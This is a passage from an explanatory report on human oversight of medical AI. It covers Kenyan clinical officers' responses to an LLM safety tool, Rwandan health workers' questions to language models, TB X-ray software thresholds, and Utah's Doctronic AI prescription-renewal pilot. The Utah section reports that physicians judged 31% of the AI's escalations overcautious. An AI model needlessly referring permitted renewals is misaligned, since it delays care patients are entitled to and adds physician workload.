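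The larger problem here was that officers did not use good advice, whereas people in the experiments with planted errors accepted too much bad advice. One likely reason is the frequency of the alerts. In the earlier quality study, the model raised a red alert at its first check in 35% to 45% of visits handled by officers who had the tool. Responding also takes time, and Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. The order may also matter, since officers commit to a plan before seeing the model's criticism, whereas the radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw the AI's suggestion before giving their own rating.

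If Penda forced officers to follow every red alert, all 918 safe recommendations would take effect, but so would all 42 unsafe ones, up from the 25 that officers followed at least in part. That might still be better on average, but the counts don't measure how severe each harm would be. Officers, the only people who can see when the model is wrong about a patient, could also no longer overrule it.

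A less drastic option would be to send disagreements to a remote doctor. If she reviewed only the outright rejections, she would see 232 of every 1,000 red alerts and, by the panel's standards, find the officer wrong in 214 of them. This would use her time efficiently, but she would miss the unsafe advice that officers had followed, so she would also need to read a sample of the alerts they accepted.

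### Why officers seemed to prefer harmful advice

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a study of the older, button-operated version, appears to show a more worrying pattern. In 1,469 consultations, officers adopted 58% of the model's harmful recommendations at least in part. The officer's first notes already contained a safety concern in 547 visits. After consulting the model, officers reduced the risk in only 118 of these visits (22%). The paper concludes that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

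These percentages are not really comparable. The researchers re-examined the harmful recommendations rated as major concerns and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the officer had already written down. An officer "adopts" advice like that by leaving her plan unchanged, but she has to change her plan to benefit from a correction. In 62% of all consultations, officers changed nothing in response to the model.

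The red alerts in the later trial provide a fairer comparison, because a red alert calls for a change whether it is right or wrong. Officers followed, at least in part, 78% of the safe advice and 60% of the unsafe advice, so the apparent preference for harmful advice disappears. The 60% figure is imprecise because there were only 42 unsafe alerts. Still, both studies fit the simpler explanation that officers tend to keep their own plans.

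If so, the greatest danger may come from mistakes that the officer and the model share, because the officer then sees a green tick and has no reason to reconsider. Korom and colleagues report that physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the model's last check of the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where its last check of the treatment was green. The error rates were much higher after a red result (46.2% and 68.1%), so the colours are informative, but a green tick is weak evidence that a plan is sound.

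### Why the trial found no clear benefit

Agweyu and colleagues offer several explanations for the trial's result, including that treatment failures were too rare. They describe the failure rate as lower than expected, but they had planned for 2% without AI, and that is the rate they observed. The problem was that they had designed the trial to detect a halving of the rate, from 2% to 1%. Judging by the width of the confidence interval, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true reduction of 23%.

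The quality study gave reason to expect an even smaller effect. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error and all such errors were equally dangerous, removing 13% of the errors would remove 13% of the failures, or fewer than three per 1,000 patients. Confirming an effect that small would take a trial of more than 110,000 patients. (Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, puts the number at about 139,000.) The effect could be larger if AI Consult is especially good at preventing the most dangerous errors.

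Another explanation, that Penda was already too well run to improve much, fits poorly with an error rate of 57% in treatment plans. Penda does audit its clinics, and an earlier system of automatic reminders had raised the share of care that followed guidelines from 40% to over 90%. But two of its own staff, Korom and Kiptinness, once called its clinics the ideal setting for such software because the quality of care there was much lower than in wealthier places (*MCBK 2022 Lightning Round Abstracts*).

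The officers had room to improve, but few of their patients were in serious danger. Alastair Denniston, another author, points out in the University of Birmingham's account that many illnesses in primary care get better by themselves. A patient with a virus usually recovers whether or not the officer gives an unnecessary antibiotic. A trial among sicker patients would therefore be more informative. If 10% of them were expected to get worse without AI, the trial would need only about a fifth as many patients to detect the same relative reduction in that proportion.

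The 14-day follow-up is a less convincing explanation. It was too short to reveal the harm from untreated high blood pressure, for example. But if AI Consult were going to prevent that harm, officers who used it should have diagnosed or treated more cases, and they didn't. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they saw, compared with 5.5% for officers without AI, and started treatment for 23 patients, compared with 36. Longer follow-up might still reveal other benefits, but about 60% of patients in the trial had an infection or fever, and two weeks is probably long enough to detect a benefit for most of them.

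The outcome may also have been a poor measure of good care. In the quality study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some patients may come back because they wanted a drug and did not get one, so a measure that counts return visits could penalise an officer for correctly withholding it.

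The comparison group had probably benefited from AI Consult too. The trial began four days after the quality study ended, so some officers in that group had probably just spent weeks using the tool. During those weeks, the share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests that they were learning to avoid common mistakes. If they kept those habits, the trial would have underestimated how much the tool helps officers who have never used it.

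### Community health workers' questions in Rwanda

Many African patients see someone with far less training than a clinical officer. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda, who described typical patients and asked what to do. General practitioners, senior nurses and five language models answered the questions. Six senior doctors then scored the answers to about 500 of them on 11 criteria, including accuracy, omissions and potential harm, using a scale of 1 to 5.

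All five models scored higher than the clinicians. Google's Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. When the researchers asked questions in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, the scores of four models fell by an average of 0.15 points but stayed above the clinicians'. The fifth model, Meditron, gave no usable answers in Kinyarwanda. An answer from a model cost less than half a cent, compared with $5.43 for a general practitioner and $3.80 for a nurse.

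The models had some advantages. The evaluators seemed to prefer long, structured answers, and the clinicians wrote short ones that lost marks for leaving things out. Nurses had also removed 1,534 of the original 7,143 questions, including those with too little information for a sound answer. A health worker in a village may leave out an important detail, and nobody would screen her question first. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned follow-up study using recordings of real consultations, which would be a harder test.

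Local doctors and nurses gave worse answers than the model, which casts doubt on any plan to have them check its answers. They might still be useful overseers, because a doctor can recognise a good answer she would not have written. The study did not test this, but an experiment with planted errors could.

Having experts check every answer would be expensive. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that if each asked one question every working day, expert review would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the $9.17 they paid per assessment. They conclude that such human review is unsustainable and that researchers should develop automated checks.

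Reviewing a sample would be much cheaper. To be fairly sure of finding an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers, reviewers would need to check 3,000, which would cost about $27,500 at the full rate of $9.17 each. But with 60,000 questions a day, about 60 health workers would receive that wrong answer every day until someone found and corrected it.

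## Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis where there is no radiologist

A chest X-ray can reveal tuberculosis (TB) in people who feel well. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in Africa and Asia in which 40% to 79% of people with infectious TB reported no classic symptoms, such as a long-lasting cough. But someone has to read the X-ray, and some places have only one radiologist per million people, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI, 2026).

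Software can now read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. PATH's *Diagnosing TB earlier with AI-enabled X-rays* describes Hamisi Sub-County Hospital in western Kenya, where health workers use a portable X-ray machine with AI that identifies possible TB cases within minutes. Unlike a chatbot, this software does only one task, and a laboratory test can check many of its results. WHO accepts such software in place of a human reader, although it generally recommends human supervision of medical AI.

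### What WHO recommended

In March 2021, WHO said that TB programmes may use computer-aided detection software "in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays. The recommendation covers people aged 15 and over in populations where WHO advises TB screening. It applies to screening, which often means looking for TB in people who have not sought care, and to triage, which means deciding which patients at a clinic need further TB tests. WHO made the recommendation conditional and rated the evidence as low-certainty.

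WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes how its expert group compared three products with human readers. The group set each product to detect 90% of people with TB (its sensitivity), then compared the share of people without TB that it cleared (its specificity) with the readers' results in the same studies. The studies differed too much to average, so the group compared the ranges of results. Results for both the software and the readers varied widely between places, and the ranges overlapped so much that the group saw little difference. This is fairly weak evidence that the software and the readers perform similarly, because overlapping ranges can hide a consistent difference within each study.

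*Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* compared the products with an expert reader, who found 95.5% of the TB cases and cleared 42.2% of the people without TB. When the researchers set each product to find the same share of cases, none cleared significantly more people without TB than the expert, and six cleared significantly fewer. Some products can therefore match an expert, but a programme that bought one without checking its accuracy could easily get one that performs worse.

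WHO's group thought its comparison might understate the case for the software. Where radiologists are scarce, general practitioners with no training in radiology often read the X-rays, and they may be less accurate than the readers in the studies.

However, the software checks for fewer diseases than a radiologist does. The group had no data on how well the software detected diseases other than TB, so a person with lung cancer might get a low TB score and go home reassured. Some developers now sell software that screens for other conditions too, but WHO's recommendation covers only TB of the lungs.

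The recommendation has changed little since. WHO (2025) kept it as a conditional recommendation in its guidelines on TB and other illnesses. In June 2025 WHO approved six products after an independent assessment, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO still did not recommend the software for children under 15, and in July 2026 CHAI described the evidence in children as "still emerging".

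WHO recommends checking children who have been in close contact with a TB patient, using symptoms, a chest X-ray or both, but a person still has to read the X-rays. Some developers set lower age limits for their software than WHO does. In a 2021 guide for the UN-hosted Stop TB Partnership, Qin lists one product that its developer intended for children as young as four and another for children from six.

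### From a score to a diagnosis

A typical screening programme works as follows:

1. A radiographer takes the X-ray and checks that the image is good enough to use.
2. The software gives the image an abnormality score, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 depending on the product. A higher score means that TB is more likely, but the score is not itself a probability.
3. If the score reaches a threshold that the programme has chosen, the person coughs up sputum (mucus from the lungs) for a molecular test, which looks for genetic material from TB bacteria.
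4. A person who tests positive can start treatment. A person whose score was below the threshold gets no molecular test.

Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, of whom 10 have TB, with software that has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The software flags nine of the 10 people with TB and misses one. It also flags 30% of the 990 people without TB, or 297 people, so the laboratory has to test 306 people to find nine cases.

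Moving the threshold changes both numbers. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible values.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People sent for a molecular test | Cases flagged | Cases missed | Share of tests that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 90% | 107 | 8 | 2 | 7.5% |
| Middle | 90% | 70% | 306 | 9 | 1 | 2.9% |
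| Low | 100% | 30% | 703 | 10 | 0 | 1.4% |

At the high threshold, the programme needs about 13 tests for each case it finds. Finding the ninth case takes another 199 tests, and the tenth takes 397 more.

Real scores show a similar pattern. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) covers 52,835 people in Uganda whose X-rays a product called qXR scored from 0 to 1. Among people who took the molecular test, about one in four of those who scored at least 0.9 had TB, compared with one in 127 of those who scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

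A programme has to choose the score above which a person gets a molecular test. As with paying for a review, the test is worthwhile only if the person's probability of having TB is higher than the cost of the test divided by the harm from a missed case. Sung and colleagues looked for the scores at which that probability was 2%, which amounts to accepting 50 tests for each case found, and also tried 1%, or 100 tests per case. Radiologists make the same trade-off when they decide which X-rays look suspicious, but they rarely have to state it as a number.

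The meaning of a low score also depends on who is being screened. In the example, 694 people score below the threshold and one of them has TB. In a clinic where 150 of 1,000 patients have TB, software with the same sensitivity and specificity would clear 610 patients, 15 of whom would have TB. A coughing patient who is cleared is therefore much more likely to have TB than a passer-by who is cleared, about 2.5% against 0.14%. WHO expects patients cleared by triage to be examined for other illnesses, which gives clinics that have a clinician another chance to notice TB.

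### What replaces the radiologist

The programme relies on three safeguards instead of a radiologist: independent validation before it buys the software, a threshold set on local data, and the molecular test.

WHO requires software to be validated on X-rays that its developers have never had access to, because software can do well on images it was trained on and badly on new ones. The Global Fund, which finances many TB programmes, lists the products its grants may pay for in its *List of eligible X-rays systems and CAD/AI software for TB Screening* (2025).

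A clinic could not do this validation itself. In draft requirements for software that replaces a reader, WHO (2024) recommends that a screening study include more than 15,350 people if 2% of them have TB. About 307 of them would then have TB, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 3.4 percentage points. A clinic that screened 30 people a day would need more than 500 working days to screen 15,350 people, and it would have to establish who had TB without relying on the software.

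Even a validated product needs a local threshold. WHO found that the same software at the same threshold varied substantially in accuracy between places, so it calls for calibration in each setting and population.

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes how Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, chose a threshold score for the software in Tondo, a poor district of Manila. Its radiologists had been sending 35% of the people they screened for a molecular test. Using six months of earlier data, the project found that a threshold of 25 out of 100 would produce the same rate, and it later adjusted that threshold.

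Matching the radiologists' referral rate does not ensure that the software refers the same people or finds as many cases. This method also requires radiologists, at least for a while. A programme that has never had one could instead give everyone a molecular test for a limited period and use the results to choose the threshold. This would cost more but would measure accuracy directly.

The molecular test is the strongest of these safeguards. In the example with 1,000 people, the software raises 297 false alarms and misses one case. Suppose the molecular test detects every case it is given and wrongly reports TB in 1% of people who don't have TB. It would then correct 294 of the false alarms, leaving three false alarms and the missed case, so the error rate would fall from 29.8% to 0.4%. In the experiments, none of the people who checked wrong AI advice came close to correcting 99% of the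 errors they saw.

The software also reduces false positives from the molecular test. If the programme gave the molecular test to all 1,000 people, about ten people without TB would test positive, as many as really have it. Testing only the people whom the software flags cuts the number of false positives to three.

This calculation assumes that the two tests make their errors independently, which is not quite true. Lungs scarred by earlier TB can produce a high score in someone who no longer has the disease. Codlin and colleagues point out that the molecular test can also give such people a false positive, even many years after treatment. In their Vietnamese data, 35% of the people had been treated for TB before. A clinician who asks about earlier TB may therefore catch an error that the two tests share.

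Other trained staff are still involved. WHO's draft requirements assume that a trained radiographer takes the X-ray and recognises problems such as an implanted device in the image. Qin's guide calls for a physician to review all the clinical evidence before making a diagnosis. A programme with no physicians would have to leave that step to a clinical officer or nurse.

### The people the software clears

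The molecular test catches the software's false alarms but not its missed cases, because people the software clears never take the test. A missed case is usually the more harmful error, because the person goes untreated and may infect others.

The cases the software misses are hard to count. In the Ugandan study, 43,886 people, or 83% of those screened, scored below 0.1. The researchers did not ask them for sputum, so they had to assume how many would have tested positive. If 0.1% would have, the software missed about 44 people and had an estimated sensitivity of 89.9% at a threshold of 0.1, but if 0.3% would have, it missed about 132 and its estimated sensitivity falls to 74.5%.

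Sung and colleagues prefer the lower figure, which is consistent with another Ugandan study that offered everyone a molecular test. The 0.3% estimate covers the whole country, and people with clear X-rays should have less TB than average. But the researchers chose to screen in neighbourhoods where they expected a lot of TB, so the true figure could be above 0.1%.

A programme could find out by testing a random sample of the people it cleared. Among 3,000 such people, it would expect about three cases if the lower figure was right and nine if the higher one was. Testing each person separately is expensive, but WHO now recommends that places with exceptionally few resources pool sputum from several people. With pools of five, the programme could check 3,000 people with 600 tests, plus a few more to find out whose sputum made a pool positive. Pooling dilutes each sample, so it might miss some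 mild cases.

Another option is to check whether people who later develop TB had been screened and cleared. Some would have caught TB after the screening, so not every case would be the software's mistake. But in *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis*, researchers gave people without symptoms a detailed scan and followed them for five years. Of the 18 diagnosed with TB in that time, 14 had shown signs of active or inactive TB on the first scan. Reviewing the earlier X-rays of people who were cleared and later diagnosed could therefore reveal what the software tends to miss.

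Without such checks, a programme can mistake a bad threshold for a good one. In the table above, the high threshold misses the most cases but has the highest share of positive laboratory tests, so a manager who looked only at laboratory results would think it was the most efficient.

Some people whom the software flags also go undiagnosed. Of the 8,038 people in Uganda whom the researchers asked for sputum, 819 had no valid result, mostly because they did not provide a sample. If TB was as common among these 819 as among the people with valid results, about 43 of them had it, roughly as many as the software missed on the lower estimate. The number may be smaller, because people who can't cough up sputum may be less likely to have TB. WHO has begun to recommend tongue swabs, but only for people who can't produce sputum, because swabs detect less TB than sputum tests do.

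### Different patients, machines and versions

The same score can indicate a different risk of TB in different people. In Uganda, men under 40 had a 2% chance of testing positive at a score of 0.47, but women of 40 or over had the same chance only at 0.89. Men had more TB, and older people had more lung abnormalities from other causes.

Sung and colleagues therefore tried separate thresholds by age and sex. With specificity held at 96.1%, sensitivity rose only slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%. But an older woman with TB and a score of 0.7, who would get a molecular test under the common threshold of 0.65, would not get one under her group's threshold of 0.89.

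The software's results also depend on the equipment. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, a 2025 study from South Africa and Lesotho, found that accuracy varied between X-ray machines and was lower in older people and people who had had TB before. *Bridging the analog divide*, a Vietnamese study, found that software gave higher scores to photographs of printed films than to digital versions of the same X-rays. Its overall ability to tell TB from other results did not change significantly, but a clinic that used photographs with a threshold meant for digital images would send more people for testing.

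A software update can have a similar effect immediately. Codlin and colleagues ran two versions of Lunit INSIGHT CXR on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, all of whom had taken a molecular test. The newer version raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61.

| Version and threshold | Cases flagged, of 280 | People without TB flagged, of 2,428 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
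| Older version, 0.217 | 253 | 1,315 | 90.4% | 45.8% |
| Newer version, 0.217 | 270 | 1,868 | 96.4% | 23.1% |
| Newer version, 0.480 | 253 | 1,380 | 90.4% | 43.2% |

A programme that installed the update and kept its old threshold would run 570 more molecular tests, an increase of 36%, and find 17 more cases. When the researchers raised the threshold to match the older version's sensitivity, the newer version was no better than the older one. Specificity would probably be higher in ordinary screening, because most people in this study had taken the molecular test only after a radiologist thought their X-ray suggested TB.

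This programme would at least notice the problem, because its laboratory would suddenly have far more work. If an update lowered the scores instead, fewer people would be sent for testing, more people with TB would go home undiagnosed, and nobody would have an obvious reason to investigate.

Developers could prevent this by telling programmes when an update changes the scores. Codlin and colleagues criticise developers for giving too little guidance, and *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) recommends that programmes record the version they use and recheck its performance after any substantial update. As a simple precaution, programmes could keep a few hundred old X-rays with known results and run every new version on them before using it on patients. This would reveal a shift in the scores, but it would not measure sensitivity precisely unless many of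 the X-rays were from people with TB.

### When molecular tests run short

Cheaper software can make the shortage of laboratory tests worse. In July 2026 CHAI and Unitaid, another global health organisation, announced a price of $2,500 to $2,850 a year for each X-ray machine, with unlimited use. The price had been $7,000 to $12,000. At the new price, software for a machine that screened 10,000 people a year would cost less than 30 cents per person. But if the software flagged people at the rate in the example, those 10,000 people would need 3,060 molecular tests.

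The Manila project raised the threshold twice because of its workload. Min reports that the software referred 37.5% of people for testing in the first two weeks, more than planned, so the project raised the threshold from 25 to 28. Eight months later, 32.6% of people were being referred, and 4.9% of everyone screened tested positive. The project then raised the threshold to 32, after which referrals fell below 25% and the share of those screened who tested positive fell to 4.2%.

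For every 1,000 people screened, that last change avoided at least 76 referrals, but the project also found about seven fewer cases. If the people screened before and after the change were similar, up to one in 11 of the avoided referrals would have led to a diagnosis. That is a high proportion compared with Uganda, where one in 127 people with the lowest scores that researchers tested had TB. But the people screened before and after may have differed, because the project moved around the district and TB may have been less common in the places it visited later.

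Raising the threshold can still be the right decision. Suppose the laboratory in the example can do only 107 tests for every 1,000 people screened. If the programme keeps the middle threshold and tests the first 107 of the 306 people flagged, it will find about three cases. If it uses the high threshold, it will find eight with the same number of tests.

The study in IDSA Reporter's *Adding CRP to CAD-guided TB screening offers no benefit* (2026) found no advantage in adding a cheap blood test for C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, between the X-ray and the molecular test. New molecular tests that can be done near the patient may do more to relieve the shortage, and WHO has begun to recommend them.

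A radiologist can recheck the flagged X-rays and remove some of the false alarms before they reach the laboratory. A programme without one has to use the scores to choose whom to test. It could test people from the highest score down and keep a list of everyone else above the middle threshold. It would find the same eight cases with its 107 tests, but it would not have told the ninth person with TB that their X-ray was clear, and it could call that person back when more tests arrived.

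## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions under an agreement with staged physician review. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a video clinic. A laboratory test can show whether a TB programme's software raised a false alarm, but no such test exists for a prescription renewal, so Utah relies on physicians to judge the AI's decisions. It plans to withdraw their review in stages, with physicians reading fewer decisions as evidence of safety accumulates.

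According to Doctronic's proposal to the state, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas, and a few counties have none. Even so, Utah is not as short of doctors as rural Kenya.

### What Utah allowed

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Despite the title, this AI office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic all signed it in October 2025, for 12 months. The service opened that December, as Deseret News (2026) reports. The agreement relaxes four sets of rules:

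- The AI may authorise a renewal and send it to a pharmacist.
- The Division will not act against Doctronic for practising without a licence, provided the company keeps to the agreement.
- The Division will not discipline a health professional whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber, and who has no direct contact with the patient.
- The AI does not have to keep the medical records that Utah requires of other telehealth providers.

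Patients keep their right to sue. Utah could waive only its own rules, and the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law also does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

The AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. Most of the 190 are drugs like statins, contraceptives and antidepressants, but they also include apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding.

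A renewal takes four steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine.
2. The software compares the label with her dispensing record in Surescripts, a national prescription network.
3. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It sends the renewal to her pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician.

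The AI must escalate if the dispensing record contains a newer prescription with a different dose, the patient's answers conflict, the case falls outside guidelines, or she may have a complication from the drug. She can also ask for a physician at any point. But if the software cannot read the label or match her name to it, she gets only an email address for technical support.

### How the review shrinks

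The signed agreement has three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. They also analyse escalated cases every quarter.

Press accounts differ about the later phases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase 2 as a check on 10% of cases. The agreement contradicts this, as does the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). According to that response, in phase 2 clinicians review prescriptions soon after the AI issues them, and random sampling begins only in phase 3.

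The state has since changed the rule for leaving phase 1. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now moves to phase 2 separately, after pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If each class counts as a group, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals before all the groups have left phase 1.

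The change matters most for drugs that few patients take. If blood thinners made up 2% of renewals, the old rule would have allowed the AI to start renewing them without prior review after physicians had checked about five blood thinner renewals.

Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with its AI, but the agreement sets no minimum rate. Utah's other pilots have one. The Utah Department of Commerce has published the thresholds for Legion Health's pilot, in which an AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. In "care-pathway" pilots, an AI can start treatment as well as continue it. Nolla Health's AI, for example, diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams.

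| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Care-pathway pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription goes out | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | 250 requests | Every prescription, by two physicians |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed "hard stop" |
| Full or regular review afterwards | Every decision for 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Weekly |
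| Long-term review | 5% to 10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy in the acne pilot, that requires the AI to hand over the case. The agreement rates required in the table do not rise with risk, since an AI that makes a new diagnosis needs a lower rate than one that continues a drug a doctor chose. But the care-pathway pilots are stricter in other ways. A severe injury to a patient pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns the whole pilot to full physician review.

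Utah announced more health AI pilots in October 2026, for uses including prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). All three new pilots could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*.

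It is unclear whether Doctronic's own pilot continued after its 12 months ended that October. According to the state's FAQ, the AI office decides whether to extend the pilot, but the FAQ records no decision. The Utah Department of Commerce's list of announcements includes the new pilots but no extension for Doctronic. No account confirms that the pilot moved past phase 1. Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in that phase after seven months, and the FAQ does not mention any medication group that has moved to a later one.

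### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, she wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overcautious.

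| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, physician agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated, physician thought it overcautious | 87 |

*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the results very reasonable. They are encouraging, but the 97% figure overstates how often physicians agreed with the AI. A second physician saw a recommended renewal only if the first had objected to it, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If two physicians each objected to a random 20% of renewals, at least one of them would still approve 96%. The 91% figure is a fairer measure, and it would fall short of Legion's standard if Legion's reviewers counted agreement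 in the same way.

But an objection does not mean that a renewal was dangerous. Physicians also disagree with each other, and the second physician agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, so a human doctor's renewals might score no better than 91%. The state could test this by having reviewers judge a mix of renewals by physicians and the AI without knowing which were which.

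The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Frequent objections would make it harder for the company to win approval for phase 2, so the reviewers have a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks them to be. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, and neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. Fierce Healthcare also reports that the state has begun an independent review.

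The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss what it missed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a Surescripts record may lack, including recent laboratory results, new diagnoses and hospital notes. For example, a specialist may have stopped a drug last month while the old prescription still looks active. If the patient does not mention it, the AI and the reviewing physician will probably both approve the renewal, and the case will count as agreement.

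The AI office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's full record or hold a video visit first. It preferred to have Doctronic recommend one or the other and let the patient decline both. The office cites an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could shut out many of the people the service is meant to help.

The office argued that a full record would add little safety because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes laboratory tests for several drugs on the list. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel would need current results on file, a physician visit after about 90 days and a physician's review twice a year after that. The proposal is in effect stricter for the riskiest drugs than for the rest, which is more defensible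 than the office's general argument. The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The state has since removed it, along with butalbital, a headache medicine.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. But a physician had to authorise every prescription during those months, so the lack of incidents cannot establish how safe the AI would be alone.

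### What 250 clean reviews can establish

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The AI may still make serious errors, because a rare one can easily be absent from 250 cases. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result:

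(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works well unless *n* is very small.

| Reviews with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors that rate would cause in 10,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate could be far lower than these limits. But for the five blood-thinner renewals in the earlier example, the exact limit is 45%, so five clean reviews would be almost no evidence of safety. Requiring 250 in each medication group lowers each group's limit to 1.2%.

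The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 2.4%. And it assumes that the cases are independent, which is less likely now that the state counts prescriptions instead of patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. A patient who renews three blood pressure drugs adds three to the count, but those three renewals probably provide less information than three from different people.

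A later change to the AI can make the reviews out of date. Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, said that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found many escalations overcautious. In the table of results, 87 of every 1,000 requests went to a physician unnecessarily, so better tuning could save a lot of work, but it could also approve some of the 193 requests that needed a physician. Doctronic could not learn how often this happened from reviews of the cautious version, so it would have to repeat at least some of them.

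### What a 10% sample can catch

If the AI makes 10,000 renewals in phase 3, ten of them harmful, and physicians review a random 10%, they would see one harmful renewal on average. The chance that they would see none is 35% (0.9¹⁰), or 60% with a 5% sample.

Sampling is much better at revealing common errors than rare ones. If an update made 5% of renewals wrong, a random sample of 100 would have a 99% chance of including at least one wrong renewal. The state could therefore learn from a monthly sample that the AI had deteriorated, if the reviewers recognised the mistake. The pilot has to rely more on the AI, the patient or the pharmacist to stop rare errors by referring doubtful cases to a physician, as nurses did in the task-shifting trials.

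Reviewers could find more harmful renewals with the same amount of work by concentrating on risky drugs. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 renewals are for blood thinners, and these include five of the ten harmful ones. If physicians read all 500 and a random 500 of the others, they would expect to find just over five harmful renewals, instead of the one expected from a random 1,000. They would still need the random sample, because nobody can be certain in advance which drugs are risky.

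### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a physician has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this assessment can spend months or years on an outdated treatment. They also objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live.

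The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in a letter to the board. It said that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. This answers the call for immediate suspension, but it does not justify phases 2 and 3, in which patients can receive a drug before a physician has reviewed the case.

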